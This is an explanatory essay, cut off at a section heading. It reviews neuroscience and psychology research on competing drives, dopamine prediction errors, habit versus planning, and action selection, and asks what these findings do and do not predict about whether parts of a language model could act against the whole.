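# Competing drives in the brain and what they do and do not predict about AI

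## What does it mean for part of an agent to act against the whole?

People often act against goals they sincerely hold. A smoker may light a cigarette while sincerely telling a friend that she means to quit. CDC's survey report *Adult Smoking Cessation* found that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and 53.3% tried, but only 8.8% succeeded. Philosophers call an action against one's better judgment weak-willed, or akratic, from the Greek for lack of self-control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, they usually mean a single action rather than a flaw of character.

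People often explain a smoker's failure to quit by saying that part of the smoker wants the cigarette while another part wants to quit. Neuroscientists have looked for such parts in people with addictions, compulsive disorders, surgically disconnected brain hemispheres, or dissociative identity disorder, in which a person reports more than one identity. Some people now ask whether a language model could also contain a part that works against the rest of it. For both people and language models, the answer depends on what counts as a part and how much a part must be able to do.

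### Agents, subsystems and drives

An agent is a system that selects actions in pursuit of goals, using information about its situation. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turned this idea into a test of whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. The mouse goes where it chose to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore wins the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this, a mouse that is an agent will switch to choosing left. A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired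 the heater to cool the room.

A subsystem is a part of an agent with its own inputs and its own influence on what the agent does. A drive is an internal state, such as thirst, that pushes behaviour toward one kind of outcome. An agent is unified to the extent that a single process weighs what the agent knows and wants and determines what it does. An agent can have several drives and still be unified, like an animal that is both hungry and thirsty and drinks first because the thirst is worse.

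### Three grades of division

In the mildest kind of division, **competing signals** feed one decision. If the smoker is divided in this way, her craving and her intention to quit are weighed together, and tonight the craving is stronger. The more a researcher weakens the craving or raises the price of cigarettes, the less likely she should be to smoke, and no action should bypass the weighing. Such graded trade-offs are easy to find, but they are weak evidence for this kind of division because more divided minds would usually show some too.

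**Separate controllers** are subsystems that can each produce action without the other. The smoker might reach for the packet whenever coffee arrives, through a process that does not involve her plans at all. The key evidence for separate controllers is a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain area removes one kind of control and spares the other, while damage to a second area does the reverse. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, review such a pattern in rats with damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Rats with damage to its dorsomedial part soon respond out of habit, whatever the reward is now worth to them. Rats with damage to its dorsolateral part keep adjusting to the reward's current worth even after long training.

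A one-way shift is weaker evidence for two separate controllers. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reports that disrupting an area at the front of the right hemisphere made people rely more on the less flexible of two ways of choosing. That fits two controllers, but a single decision process that had lost one of its inputs might shift the same way.

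**Separate agents** would each have their own information, their own goals and a flexible choice of means. The smoker would contain one if part of her found out that the friend had thrown the cigarettes away and invented an errand that led past the shop, while the rest of her knew nothing of the plan. A researcher would have to apply something like the mouse test to that part, by blocking its usual route to the outcome to see whether it finds another, and by giving it a fact that the rest of the person lacks to see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Ingenuity alone is not enough, since an undivided person can be very resourceful in satisfying a craving. The leading human candidates are patients in whom a surgeon has cut the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, because their two hemispheres can hold different information.

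The smoker's behaviour alone does not show which of these accounts is right. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that weakness of will requires some division of the mind. In his example, I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower there, and you come in because you crave a look at it. My wish caused your action but was not your reason for it. Davidson saw no puzzle in this, because the cause and the effect are in different minds. He concluded that a desire that makes someone act against her better judgment must likewise be in a part of her mind separate from the rest.

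Henden, in *Weakness of Will and Divisions of the Mind* (2004), answers that the story works just as well without the two minds. Just as my wish moved you indirectly, by way of the flower, the smoker's desire can move her by making her ignore the principle that one should do what one judges best. This requires only that a desire can have more causal force than it deserves as a reason. Henden's argument seems right, so the default should be to start from competing signals and assume something stronger only when experimental results require it. Zina Ward makes a related point in *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* on the Brains Blog: a theory that relies on partitions in the mind is only as plausible as those partitions.

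### Learning from reward

Where do the competing signals get their strength? Much of the answer, for animals and for many machines, is learning from reward, and the central quantity in it is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's previous state, or situation, and s′ is its current one. V(s) is the learner's estimate of all the reward still to come from s, r is the reward it received between the two states, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. So the error δ compares the learner's new estimate, including any reward just received, with its earlier one. The learner then adds a fraction of δ, set by the learning rate, to V(s).

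In this example, a monkey sees a light, waits through a pause and gets juice worth 10 units, which ends the trial. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and every estimate starts at zero.

| Trial | δ from light to pause | δ from pause to juice | V(light) afterwards | V(pause) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
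| After many | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise. On the second, the pause already has some value, so reaching it produces an error that raises the value of the light. In this way, value spreads backwards to the earliest reliable sign of reward. After training, the juice produces no error, but the light produces an error of 0.9 × 9 − 0 = 8.1 if it comes on at unpredictable moments. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is −10.

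Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like this. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts a 1997 finding by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. Between 55 and 80% of the neurons recorded in macaques fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward. Their firing did not change after a fully expected reward, and it decreased when an expected reward did not come.

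Later experiments intervened on the neurons. An animal that already knows one cue predicts food normally learns nothing about a second cue added beside it, because no prediction error is left to learn from. Artificially stimulating dopamine neurons made rats learn about the second cue. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) stimulated neurons upstream of the dopamine neurons, in the mouse striatum, whose activity resembles V. The dopamine neurons responded with a burst when the stimulation began and a dip when it stopped, much as the difference γV(s′) − V(s) requires.

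The equation does not cover everything dopamine does. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine in rats tracked prediction errors about cues that had no value. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine in another region of the striatum, in mice, tracked how unexpected the animal's own movement was, regardless of reward, and made the mouse more likely to repeat the movement.

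*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) poses a more basic challenge. Mice that got a cue and sugar water every ten minutes learned the link in about 9 pairings, while mice that got them every minute needed about 94, so both groups took roughly the same total time. Standard versions of the theory assume that more pairings in an hour produce more learning. So a good share of dopamine neurons carry a signal very like δ, but researchers still dispute whether the brain learns by the algorithm the equation comes from.

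### Model-based and model-free control

A learner can use its experience of reward in two ways. Under model-based control, it chooses by working out where each action would lead, while under model-free control it skips that step and relies on stored values of past actions. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* uses the example of an action with a 40% chance of leading to a state worth 10 points. If the other results are worth nothing, the action is worth 4. A model-based learner stores the 40% and the 10 separately and multiplies them when it has to choose. A model-free learner stores just the 4, which it has learned from prediction errors over many tries.

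If the 10 drops to zero, the model-based learner values the action at zero as soon as it learns of the change. The model-free learner still has its stored value of 4, and keeps acting on it until it has experienced the worse outcome enough times to lower that value. This makes model-free control a natural candidate for explaining habit, a response that a situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is currently worth. The advantage of model-free control is that it needs little computation. With three possible actions at each step, a planner looking ten steps ahead faces 59,049 different sequences, while a model-free learner only looks up stored numbers.

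In a stable world, the difference between model-based and model-free learning may never show. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, point out that both methods arrive at the same behaviour given enough practice. They conflict when something changes and one adapts sooner. The two methods also need not correspond to separate controllers in the brain. Daw, Gershman and colleagues expected to find a purely model-free signal in the human striatum, but *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) reports a signal that mixed both kinds of prediction in about the same proportions as people's choices did.

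### Transformers and planning agents

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most of today's language models. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream at that token's position. A stack of layers then adds to the stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the cycle for every component: read from the stream, compute, add the result back. The final state is therefore a plain sum:

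final state = starting vector + everything the attention heads added + everything the feed-forward networks added

The model converts this final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 73% and 27%. The program draws a token, appends it to the text and starts again. Because the state is a sum, a researcher can split a token's score into the contributions from each component, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) does.

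This looks like competing signals by design, with many influences adding up to one set of scores. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) treats the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. But a shared output does not rule out one part acting against the whole. A person's habits and plans can conflict even though both use the same hands. The residual stream also has thousands of dimensions, so some components could exchange information that others make little use of.

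The numbers inside the components, called weights, come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights using huge amounts of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The error is in predicting text, and no reward is involved. Later training adds reward. People compare the model's answers, or a program checks them, for instance by running code the model has written, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a conversation does not reinforce anything the way juice changes a monkey's estimates.

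Kenton and colleagues conclude that a trained program with a frozen policy is usually not an agent by their test, although the program together with its training process is. A language model with fixed weights is a less clear case, because if it is told in the prompt that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may well choose a different command.

A planning agent is also designed for model-based control, meaning that it compares the predicted results of possible actions before it acts. For that it needs a world model, which *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes in its usual form as a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent also needs a way to rank the predicted states and a search procedure that tries sequences of actions on the model.

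Many systems are called agents under a looser definition. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) defines an agent as a language model together with its context and tools, which produces a series of actions once it has a goal. Such a system may compare outcomes before each step, or it may just produce the step that usually comes next in similar tasks. It can be hard to tell from its behavior which it is doing until the task changes.

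### When a finding about brains carries over to machines

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that one can study any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure by which it solves it, and the physical parts that carry the procedure out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply the scheme to language models. Each level supplies a question to ask of any claimed parallel between a brain and a machine:

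1. Do they solve the same problem?
2. Do they solve it by the same procedure?
3. Do they have parts that play the same causal role?

The third question departs slightly from Marr, who asked how a system physically realises its procedure. Brains and chips share almost no materials, so requiring the same materials would rule out every comparison. Researchers can test causal role in both. Neuroscientists stimulate or silence a group of cells, AI researchers change the activity of a network component, and both observe the effect on behaviour.

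A match on the problem alone supports some predictions. Ku and colleagues describe one that follows from pretraining. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is common text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, which presumably appears less often in writing.

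A breakdown in the brain helps predict one in an AI only if the two systems match at the level where the breakdown happens. One theory of addiction holds that drugs keep producing a positive prediction error however well the user has learned to expect them. Suppose a program that learns backgammon from prediction errors had a fault that kept the error after one particular move from ever falling below some positive amount, however highly the program already valued that move. The program has no dopamine, but the fault would play the role the theory gives to the drug, and we could reasonably expect the program to overvalue the move more and more. A language model can write about craving a cigarette without any such match, because it has learned to predict text by people who crave cigarettes. It would write the same sentence whether or not anything inside it functioned as a craving.

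## How does a healthy brain settle on one action when needs conflict?

An animal that is both hungry and thirsty can't eat and drink at the same time, so it has to choose. Animals' drives conflict all the time, and they usually settle on one coherent action instead of getting stuck, so conflict alone is not a sign of a divided agent. Aristotle wondered whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and water at equal distances. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey and called the puzzle Buridan's ass.

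### From a bodily need to the value of an option

The first step happens in and around the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that monitors the state of the body. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes counts it among the brain's steering parts, as opposed to its learning parts. Cells there called AgRP neurons signal hunger. Other cells nearby signal thirst, some of them when the blood becomes too concentrated. *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis* calls activity in such cells necessary and sufficient for hunger and thirst. That is a strong claim if it is about feelings, since much of the evidence comes from mice, and researchers can only observe whether mice eat or drink.

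The evidence suggests that AgRP neurons mostly change how an animal responds to food, rather than directly triggering eating. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, artificially activated these neurons in mice and measured dopamine in part of the striatum. The average dopamine level did not rise when no food was present, but the dopamine response to food was much larger than usual, and the response to cocaine was smaller. The response to a chocolate pellet was modest when the pellet was unfamiliar and much larger once the mice had experience of it, so the effect of hunger depends on what the animal has learned about a food.

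The neurons seem to achieve this by releasing a brake. Activating them cut the rate of inhibitory signals reaching each dopamine neuron from about 1.32 to 0.62 per second. This alone doesn't explain why the response to food grew and the response to cocaine did not, which Bacharach and colleagues leave open. But the dopamine clearly mattered for eating. When they silenced dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived, the mice ate less over the next half hour. Silencing the neurons for five minutes later in the meal had no effect. (How dopamine relates to "wanting" matters most in addiction.)

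Hunger can also weaken an animal's avoidance of danger. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict* (Bodas, Demirci and colleagues, 2026), fruit flies had to cross an electrified zone to reach food. About 70% of flies starved for a day crossed it within five minutes, but few fed flies did. Starved flies that could not smell food avoided the shock about as much as fed flies did, so hunger had not simply made them insensitive to it. Bodas and colleagues traced the effect to a chain of neurons that combines the hunger signal with the smell of food and then quiets the cells responsible for avoiding shock.

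*Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off* notes that defence overrides feeding when an animal perceives a threat, even if the animal is hungry. The circuits for each need are fairly well understood, but according to the review *Balancing acts*, far less is known about how they coordinate.

### Releasing one action and holding back the rest

In an influential paper, *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) proposed that the brain has a dedicated mechanism for choosing one action when needs conflict. They start from an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. Each behaviour has a salience, meaning how urgently the animal's needs and surroundings support it. The saliences have to be on a common scale, or the animal could not weigh thirst against fear. They argue that this comparison takes place in the basal ganglia, a group of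 structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum.

In this proposal, the basal ganglia select an action by lifting inhibition. Their output neurons fire constantly, which blocks the areas that produce movement. The systems for feeding, drinking and escape each send a signal directly to those areas and a copy to the basal ganglia, which select the strongest. The output neurons then stop blocking the path for that action and keep blocking the others, or block them harder, so that half-started movements don't interfere with the one under way.

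One reason to have a central selector, rather than have competing systems inhibit each other directly, is that it needs fewer connections. If every one of n systems inhibits every other, the brain needs n(n − 1) connections. With a central selector it needs 2n, one to the selector and one back for each system. For 20 systems, that is 380 connections without a selector and 40 with one. Adding a twenty-first system takes 40 more connections in the first design and two in the second.

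Some of the best evidence for the gate comes from experiments that used drugs to remove the inhibition from a part of the rat midbrain that controls orienting. The rats seemed unable to resist turning toward anything that touched their whiskers and biting it if they could. They still coordinated head and mouth well, but they could no longer hold the movement back. Rats that have lost most of the forebrain can still eat, groom and defend themselves in basic ways, which suggests that several systems can each produce behaviour without the cortex. These look like separate controllers, in the sense of the previous section, but a healthy rat behaves as one agent because something arbitrates between them.

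The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has a rival account. He proposes that the brain specifies several possible actions in parallel and that they compete within the same areas of cortex that later guide the movement, with no separate stage for picking a winner. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022), a study from Cisek's group, tested this on two monkeys. The monkeys watched 15 tokens jump one by one from a central circle to one of two targets, and had to guess which target would end up with the majority. They could wait for more evidence or guess early and save time.

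As monkeys judged tokens to choose between targets, activity in the cortical areas that prepare movement followed both the evidence for each target and a growing urgency to decide. When the monkey committed to a choice, this activity changed abruptly, in a way that depended on the target chosen. Activity in the globus pallidus, which includes an output of the basal ganglia, mostly followed urgency. So the basal ganglia may do more to determine when the monkey decides than which target it chooses. But only 98 of the 637 neurons in the main analysis came from the globus pallidus, and monkeys judging tokens may not choose the way a hungry animal does.

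More recent work complicates both positions. In the classic account, one pathway through the basal ganglia excites the cortex and another inhibits it. Cho, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis*, inhibited each pathway in turn while mice weighed evidence. In the frontal area they recorded, the pathways had opposite effects on the pattern of activity that distinguished one choice from the other, but not on overall activity, contrary to the classic account. So the basal ganglia may bias a competition that also takes place in the cortex. They may also do more than allow or block actions. *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* reports that their output shapes a limb movement while it is under way.

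The two accounts disagree about where the competition happens and how much of it a central device settles. Neither needs a feeding agent and a drinking agent that plot against each other.

### The hungry and thirsty mouse

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, tested Aristotle's case in mice. They kept the mice short of both food and water, held each mouse's head still, and put two spouts at equal distances from its mouth. One spout gave water and the other liquid food, salted so that it would do little to relieve thirst. One odour signalled that both were available, and another that neither was. When both were available, the mouse got a drop of about five microlitres from whichever spout it licked first. The mice continued for hundreds of trials, until they had had enough of both.

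Mice that were both hungry and thirsty made long runs of one choice, food or water, and then suddenly switched. With hunger and thirst roughly balanced, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. They did not eat until they were full and then drink, choose at random every time, or serve whichever need was greater, which would have led to regular alternation once the two were level. The lengths of the runs fitted a process with a constant 6% chance of ending the run at each choice, or about 16 choices per run. Mice moving freely in a chamber showed a similar pattern, although they had to pass through the middle, equally far from food and water, after every reward.

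The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it still chose water, but its previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. Some of that advantage could come from how Richman and colleagues measured need. They counted how many more drops of water or food the mouse went on to take that session, which is only a rough measure of how thirsty or hungry it was at the time.

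Richman and colleagues also recorded from hundreds of neurons at once, in regions from the frontal cortex to the midbrain. About 20% of the neurons carried information about the next choice in the second before the odour, though the mouse could not yet know when the odour would come or which one it would be. Together, these neurons formed what the researchers call a goal state, spread widely across the brain. Activity became less predictive right before a switch, so the state was not just a trace of the last reward. Small movements of the mouse also predicted its choice, but less well than the neurons did.

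To test cause and effect, the experimenters used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time. Mice that had eaten and drunk their fill sometimes began to choose water, and hungry mice sometimes switched from food to water, but at other times the stimulation had no visible effect. When it worked, the mice often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. In another test, without spouts or odours, stimulation sometimes shifted the brain's activity toward the pattern that normally came before a choice of water. These tests used only two mice per condition, though with dozens of stimulations in each.

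### A landscape with two wells

Richman and colleagues explain all this with a model borrowed from the physics of diffusing particles. Imagine a ball on a surface with a well for water, a well for food and a third for everything else. The ball's position is the current goal state. Whichever well's territory it is in when the odour arrives determines what the mouse does. Thirst deepens the water well and hunger deepens the food well:

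U(x) = −log[s·T·W(x) + s·H·F(x) + O(x)]

Here U is the height of the surface at position x, T is thirst and H is hunger. W, F and O are bell-shaped bumps centred on the three wells, and s sets how much thirst and hunger count against all other needs. In each small step of time Δt, the ball rolls a little downhill and also gets a random push:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) − g·∇U·Δt + n·√Δt·ξ

∇U is the slope, ξ is a random draw from a bell curve, and g and n set the strength of the slope and of the noise. To switch from food to water, the ball has to get over the ridge between the wells. The rate of crossing is roughly proportional to e^(−B/n²), where B is the height of the ridge above the bottom of the current well, scaled by g. If extra thirst lowers B/n² from 4 to 3, the mouse will leave food about 2.7 times as often, but the exact moment it leaves will still be random.

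This model handles several cases better than a simple comparison of needs, which gives the wrong answer or none. In the model, the ball is usually already in one of the wells before the offer comes, so the mouse can choose a spout even when its needs are equal and a comparison would give no reason to choose either. The ball also keeps moving while the mouse waits, so a longer wait makes a switch more likely, whereas the result of a comparison should stay the same if neither need changes. The mice did switch more after longer waits, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.41). The model also predicts that identical stimulation will sometimes work and sometimes fail, and that activity will drift toward the boundary before a switch and then cross it quickly.

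The model's match with neural recordings made during ordinary choices is the most impressive result, because Richman and colleagues had fitted its three adjustable numbers to behaviour alone. Its match with the stimulation experiment is weaker evidence, because they multiplied the slope by a further 3.3 to get the best overlap with the experiment's results.

I think the experiment rules out a fresh, noiseless comparison of needs at every choice, but not a selector in the basal ganglia. Redgrave and colleagues had already pointed out that when options were closely matched, a selector would make an animal dither, eating a little, drinking a little and going back, unless it gave the current winner extra support. If a selector with that extra support were also noisy, it might well produce long runs and sudden switches too. The recordings didn't reveal a region that controlled switching, but they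 covered only a small fraction of the brain.

### What keeps behaviour coherent, and how it can fail

Having only one body helps an animal settle on one action. Feeding and escape need the same legs, so the animal can't do both at once. But some actions use different muscles and can happen together. Redgrave and colleagues give the example of walking forwards while looking backwards, which is possible but generally unwise. Preventing such combinations takes a higher level of control that checks whether actions make sense together. If that level failed, the animal's overall behaviour could be unreasonable even if each limb's movement was reasonable by itself.

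A shared state provides some of this coordination. In the mice, neurons that carried information about the goal tended to vary together, even across regions, so the areas that prepare different movements could start from the same goal. If the connections between regions were lost, one part of the brain might settle on food while another settled on water, though the mouse experiment did not test this.

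In the landscape model, too much noise makes the ball hop between wells, so the animal never finishes anything, while too little keeps the ball in one well long after the need has faded. Richman and colleagues suggest that the constant switching resembles disorganised behaviour in schizophrenia and that the excessive persistence resembles the restricted behaviour that some autistic people show, but they had no data from patients. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that in obsessive-compulsive disorder, the brain instead fails to register that an action has succeeded and so does not end it.

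Suppression of the losing actions can be too strong or too weak. If the basal ganglia never lift their inhibition, the animal hardly moves unless something very striking happens, and Redgrave and colleagues see a milder version of this in Parkinson's disease. If inhibition is too weak, unselected actions occur anyway, which is how they interpret the tics of Tourette's syndrome. The clearest case is the rats that bit whatever touched their whiskers. A lasting failure of inhibition is enough to explain their biting, even though it looked driven and they could not stop it.

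## Do people have two decision systems that compete?

The hungry and thirsty mouse had to choose between two things it wanted. Popular accounts of people's self-defeating behavior often describe a different conflict, between a fast, emotional, impatient decision system and a slow, rational, farsighted one. On this view, the smoker lights up because her fast system acts before her slow one can stop it.

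The idea that people have two competing decision systems conflates three claims. One is that people reason either by quick intuition or by slow deliberation. Another is that they choose actions using either stored values (model-free control) or a plan (model-based control). The third is that they value immediate rewards with an impulsive system and later rewards with a patient one. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. For example, a smoker who plans an elaborate route to the last open shop is being both model-based and impatient, and a model-free learner can store a high value for an action that brings a reward much later.

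### Fast and slow reasoning

Suppose you can draw a marble from either of two trays, and you win a prize if it is red. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, so your chance of winning is 10%. The large tray holds 100, nine of them red, so your chance is 9%. People often prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles. De Neys (2023) uses this problem in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* to introduce the standard explanation of such errors.

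The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made that explanation famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) defends a version called default-interventionist, in which a fast Type 1 process supplies a default answer and slower Type 2 reasoning may then intervene and change it. With the marbles, intuition suggests the large tray, and the person either accepts this or works out the percentages. On this account, the two processes often don't compete, because deliberation never starts. Other theorists, such as Steven Sloman, propose that the two processes run in parallel and compete.

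Evans and Stanovich define Type 1 processes as those that run by themselves once triggered and do not need working memory, the small store in which people hold information while using it. Type 2 processes need working memory and let a person think through an imagined situation while keeping it apart from the real one. Type 1 processes are often fast, biased and unconscious, but these features do not define them. Evans and Stanovich also gave up the labels "System 1" and "System 2" because they suggest two specific systems in the brain, whereas Type 1 covers many unrelated processes. Kahneman kept the labels but described the systems as useful fictions.

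The default-interventionist account predicts that correct answers to problems like the marbles usually come from deliberation. Early studies supported this. People who gave the supposedly deliberate answer took longer and scored higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure made such answers rarer. But as De Neys recounts, large replications have often found little or no effect. In research on cooperation, where some theorists expected intuition to favour generosity, experiments that limited deliberation raised the share of cooperative choices by an average of only 3.1%.

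In a more direct test, which Dewey describes in a commentary on De Neys's paper, people answer very quickly and then answer again after plenty of time to reconsider. Bago and De Neys (2017) used a tight deadline and a memory task to keep people from deliberating before the first answer. People's first answers were often correct, even on problems designed to make intuition go wrong, so many people who reasoned well had no wrong intuition to correct.

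De Neys and his collaborators have also found that people who answer wrongly often show some sign of noticing the conflict. They tend to be slower and less confident than on a matched problem where intuition and logic agree, such as one where the large tray has eleven red marbles instead of nine. This doubt can appear even in a rushed first answer. It is less clear what people are noticing. In *Logical intuition is not really about logic* (2022), Omid Ghasemi and colleagues found that superficial features of an argument could influence people's judgments as much as its validity did. So people can reach a correct answer without deliberating, but this need not involve a quick grasp of logic.

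De Neys's findings also help explain what makes people start deliberating. De Neys proposes that a problem can trigger several intuitions of different strengths, and that people deliberate when the strongest ones are nearly tied. If intuition could produce only the wrong answer, and produced it confidently, a person would have no reason to think again. This proposal is much closer to competition between signals than to a rational system correcting an irrational one.

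David Melnikoff and John Bargh object to dividing mental processes into two types. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), they argue that no one has shown that the supposed defining features of the two types (awareness, efficiency, intention and control) occur together, and that there are good reasons to think they do not. A skilled typist's keystrokes take little effort, as Type 1 processes are supposed to, but she can start and stop them at will, which is supposed to be a feature of Type 2. If these features vary independently, sorting every mental process into two types hides many of the differences between them.

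Evans, Stanovich, De Neys and two colleagues replied that their theory needs only one defining difference between the two types of process, and that the other features need not accompany it. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature unrelated to anything else would predict nothing. They also quoted several of their critics describing Type 1 processes as fast and Type 2 processes as slow, as if these features did go together. This seems a fair criticism, although a theory could make predictions from a few imperfect correlations without requiring all the features to occur together. Working memory does limit some kinds of thinking and not others, but this difference between processes gives no reason to think a person contains two reasoners with different aims.

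### How two controllers could share the work

The case for separate systems is stronger for choice than for reasoning, because damage to different parts of a rat's striatum can impair planning and habit separately. If an animal has both systems, something has to settle which one it uses when they disagree. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposes that the brain uses whichever system's predictions are more certain.

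In their model, each controller estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose the model-based controller values pressing a lever at 0.7 with a variance of 0.03, and the model-free controller values it at 0.5 with a variance of 0.01. The model uses 0.5 because that estimate has the smaller variance, even though the other is higher. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the action's value, not risk. If a lever gives a reward half the time and the animal knows this exactly, the outcome of each press is risky, but the animal has no uncertainty about the value of pressing.

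The two controllers make errors for different reasons. Stored values are slow to reflect new facts, so they are least reliable when experience is scarce. A planner makes better use of scarce experience, but Daw, Niv and Dayan assume that each additional step of planning adds error, whereas looking up a stored value adds almost none.

In their simulations, the planner's estimates were therefore more certain early in training. After long training on a single lever, the stored value took control of lever pressing, which was two steps from the food, while the planner kept control of the last step, entering the food compartment. When the animal could either press a lever or pull a chain, each for a different food, it had less experience with each action, and the planner kept control of both steps. These results match the conditions under which trained rats do or do not adjust when a food loses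 its value, the usual laboratory test of a habit.

The two controllers in this model have the same goals. Daw, Niv and Dayan write that both pursue "identical rational ends", and contrast their proposal with theories in which an impulsive emotional system interferes with a rational one. Someone who starts a new job and drives to her old office by mistake has acted on an out-of-date value, but no part of her was trying to make her late. Model-free control can defeat a person's plans in this way, through an error about how to reach a shared goal.

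Some human brain imaging fits the idea that the brain computes two sets of values side by side. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which people sometimes had to choose between a heavily practised option and one that required planning several steps ahead. Activity in one part of the striatum, the caudate, followed the planned value, while activity in another part, the putamen, followed the stored one. A region at the front of the brain followed the value of whatever the person chose, whether planned or stored. The two systems may also help each other. In another experiment they review, people behaved as if planning had trained their stored values, much as someone might rehearse a route in her head and later follow it without thinking.

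*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) reports that how much people rely on each kind of control depends on the demands of their environment. Arbitration between two controllers would produce this pattern, but so might a single decision process that varied its effort. The finding therefore does not settle whether the two controllers are separate.

### The two-step task

Most of the human evidence comes from a game called the two-step task. *Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022) describes the standard version. A player first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, and the one the player picks either pays or doesn't. The chances of payment drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

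Model-free and model-based choosers respond differently when a player chooses A, happens to land on blue, and wins. A model-free chooser picks A again because that choice was just rewarded. A model-based chooser has learned that blue is worth reaching and that B is the better way to get there, so it switches to B.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose the model-free controller starts with a value of 0.5 for both A and B. The better option on each coloured screen is also worth 0.5, and the other option 0.25. The learning rate is 0.4, and a payment counts as 1. After the win on blue, the model-free value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7, while B stays at 0.5. The model-based controller raises the value of the winning blue option to 0.7 instead, and then works out the value of each first choice:

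A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

If the player picks the better option on whichever screen comes up, the four possible results of choosing A give these differences:

| What happened after choosing A | Model-free value of A minus B | Model-based value of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Rare screen, win | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Usual screen, no win | −0.20 | −0.08 |
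| Rare screen, no win | −0.20 | +0.08 |

So a model-free chooser responds only to whether it won, while a model-based chooser responds to the combination of the win and the screen. People usually show both patterns. Researchers describe the mixture with a weight w between 0 and 1:

value used = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

A player with w = 0.39 who has just won on the rare screen would still lean towards A, by 0.61 × 0.20 − 0.39 × 0.08, or about 0.09. This formula adds the two values before the player acts, whereas in the 2005 proposal the more certain controller supplies the value by itself. Even if the formula were exactly right, it would describe two competing signals without showing that either could produce action alone.

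### Planners with the wrong model

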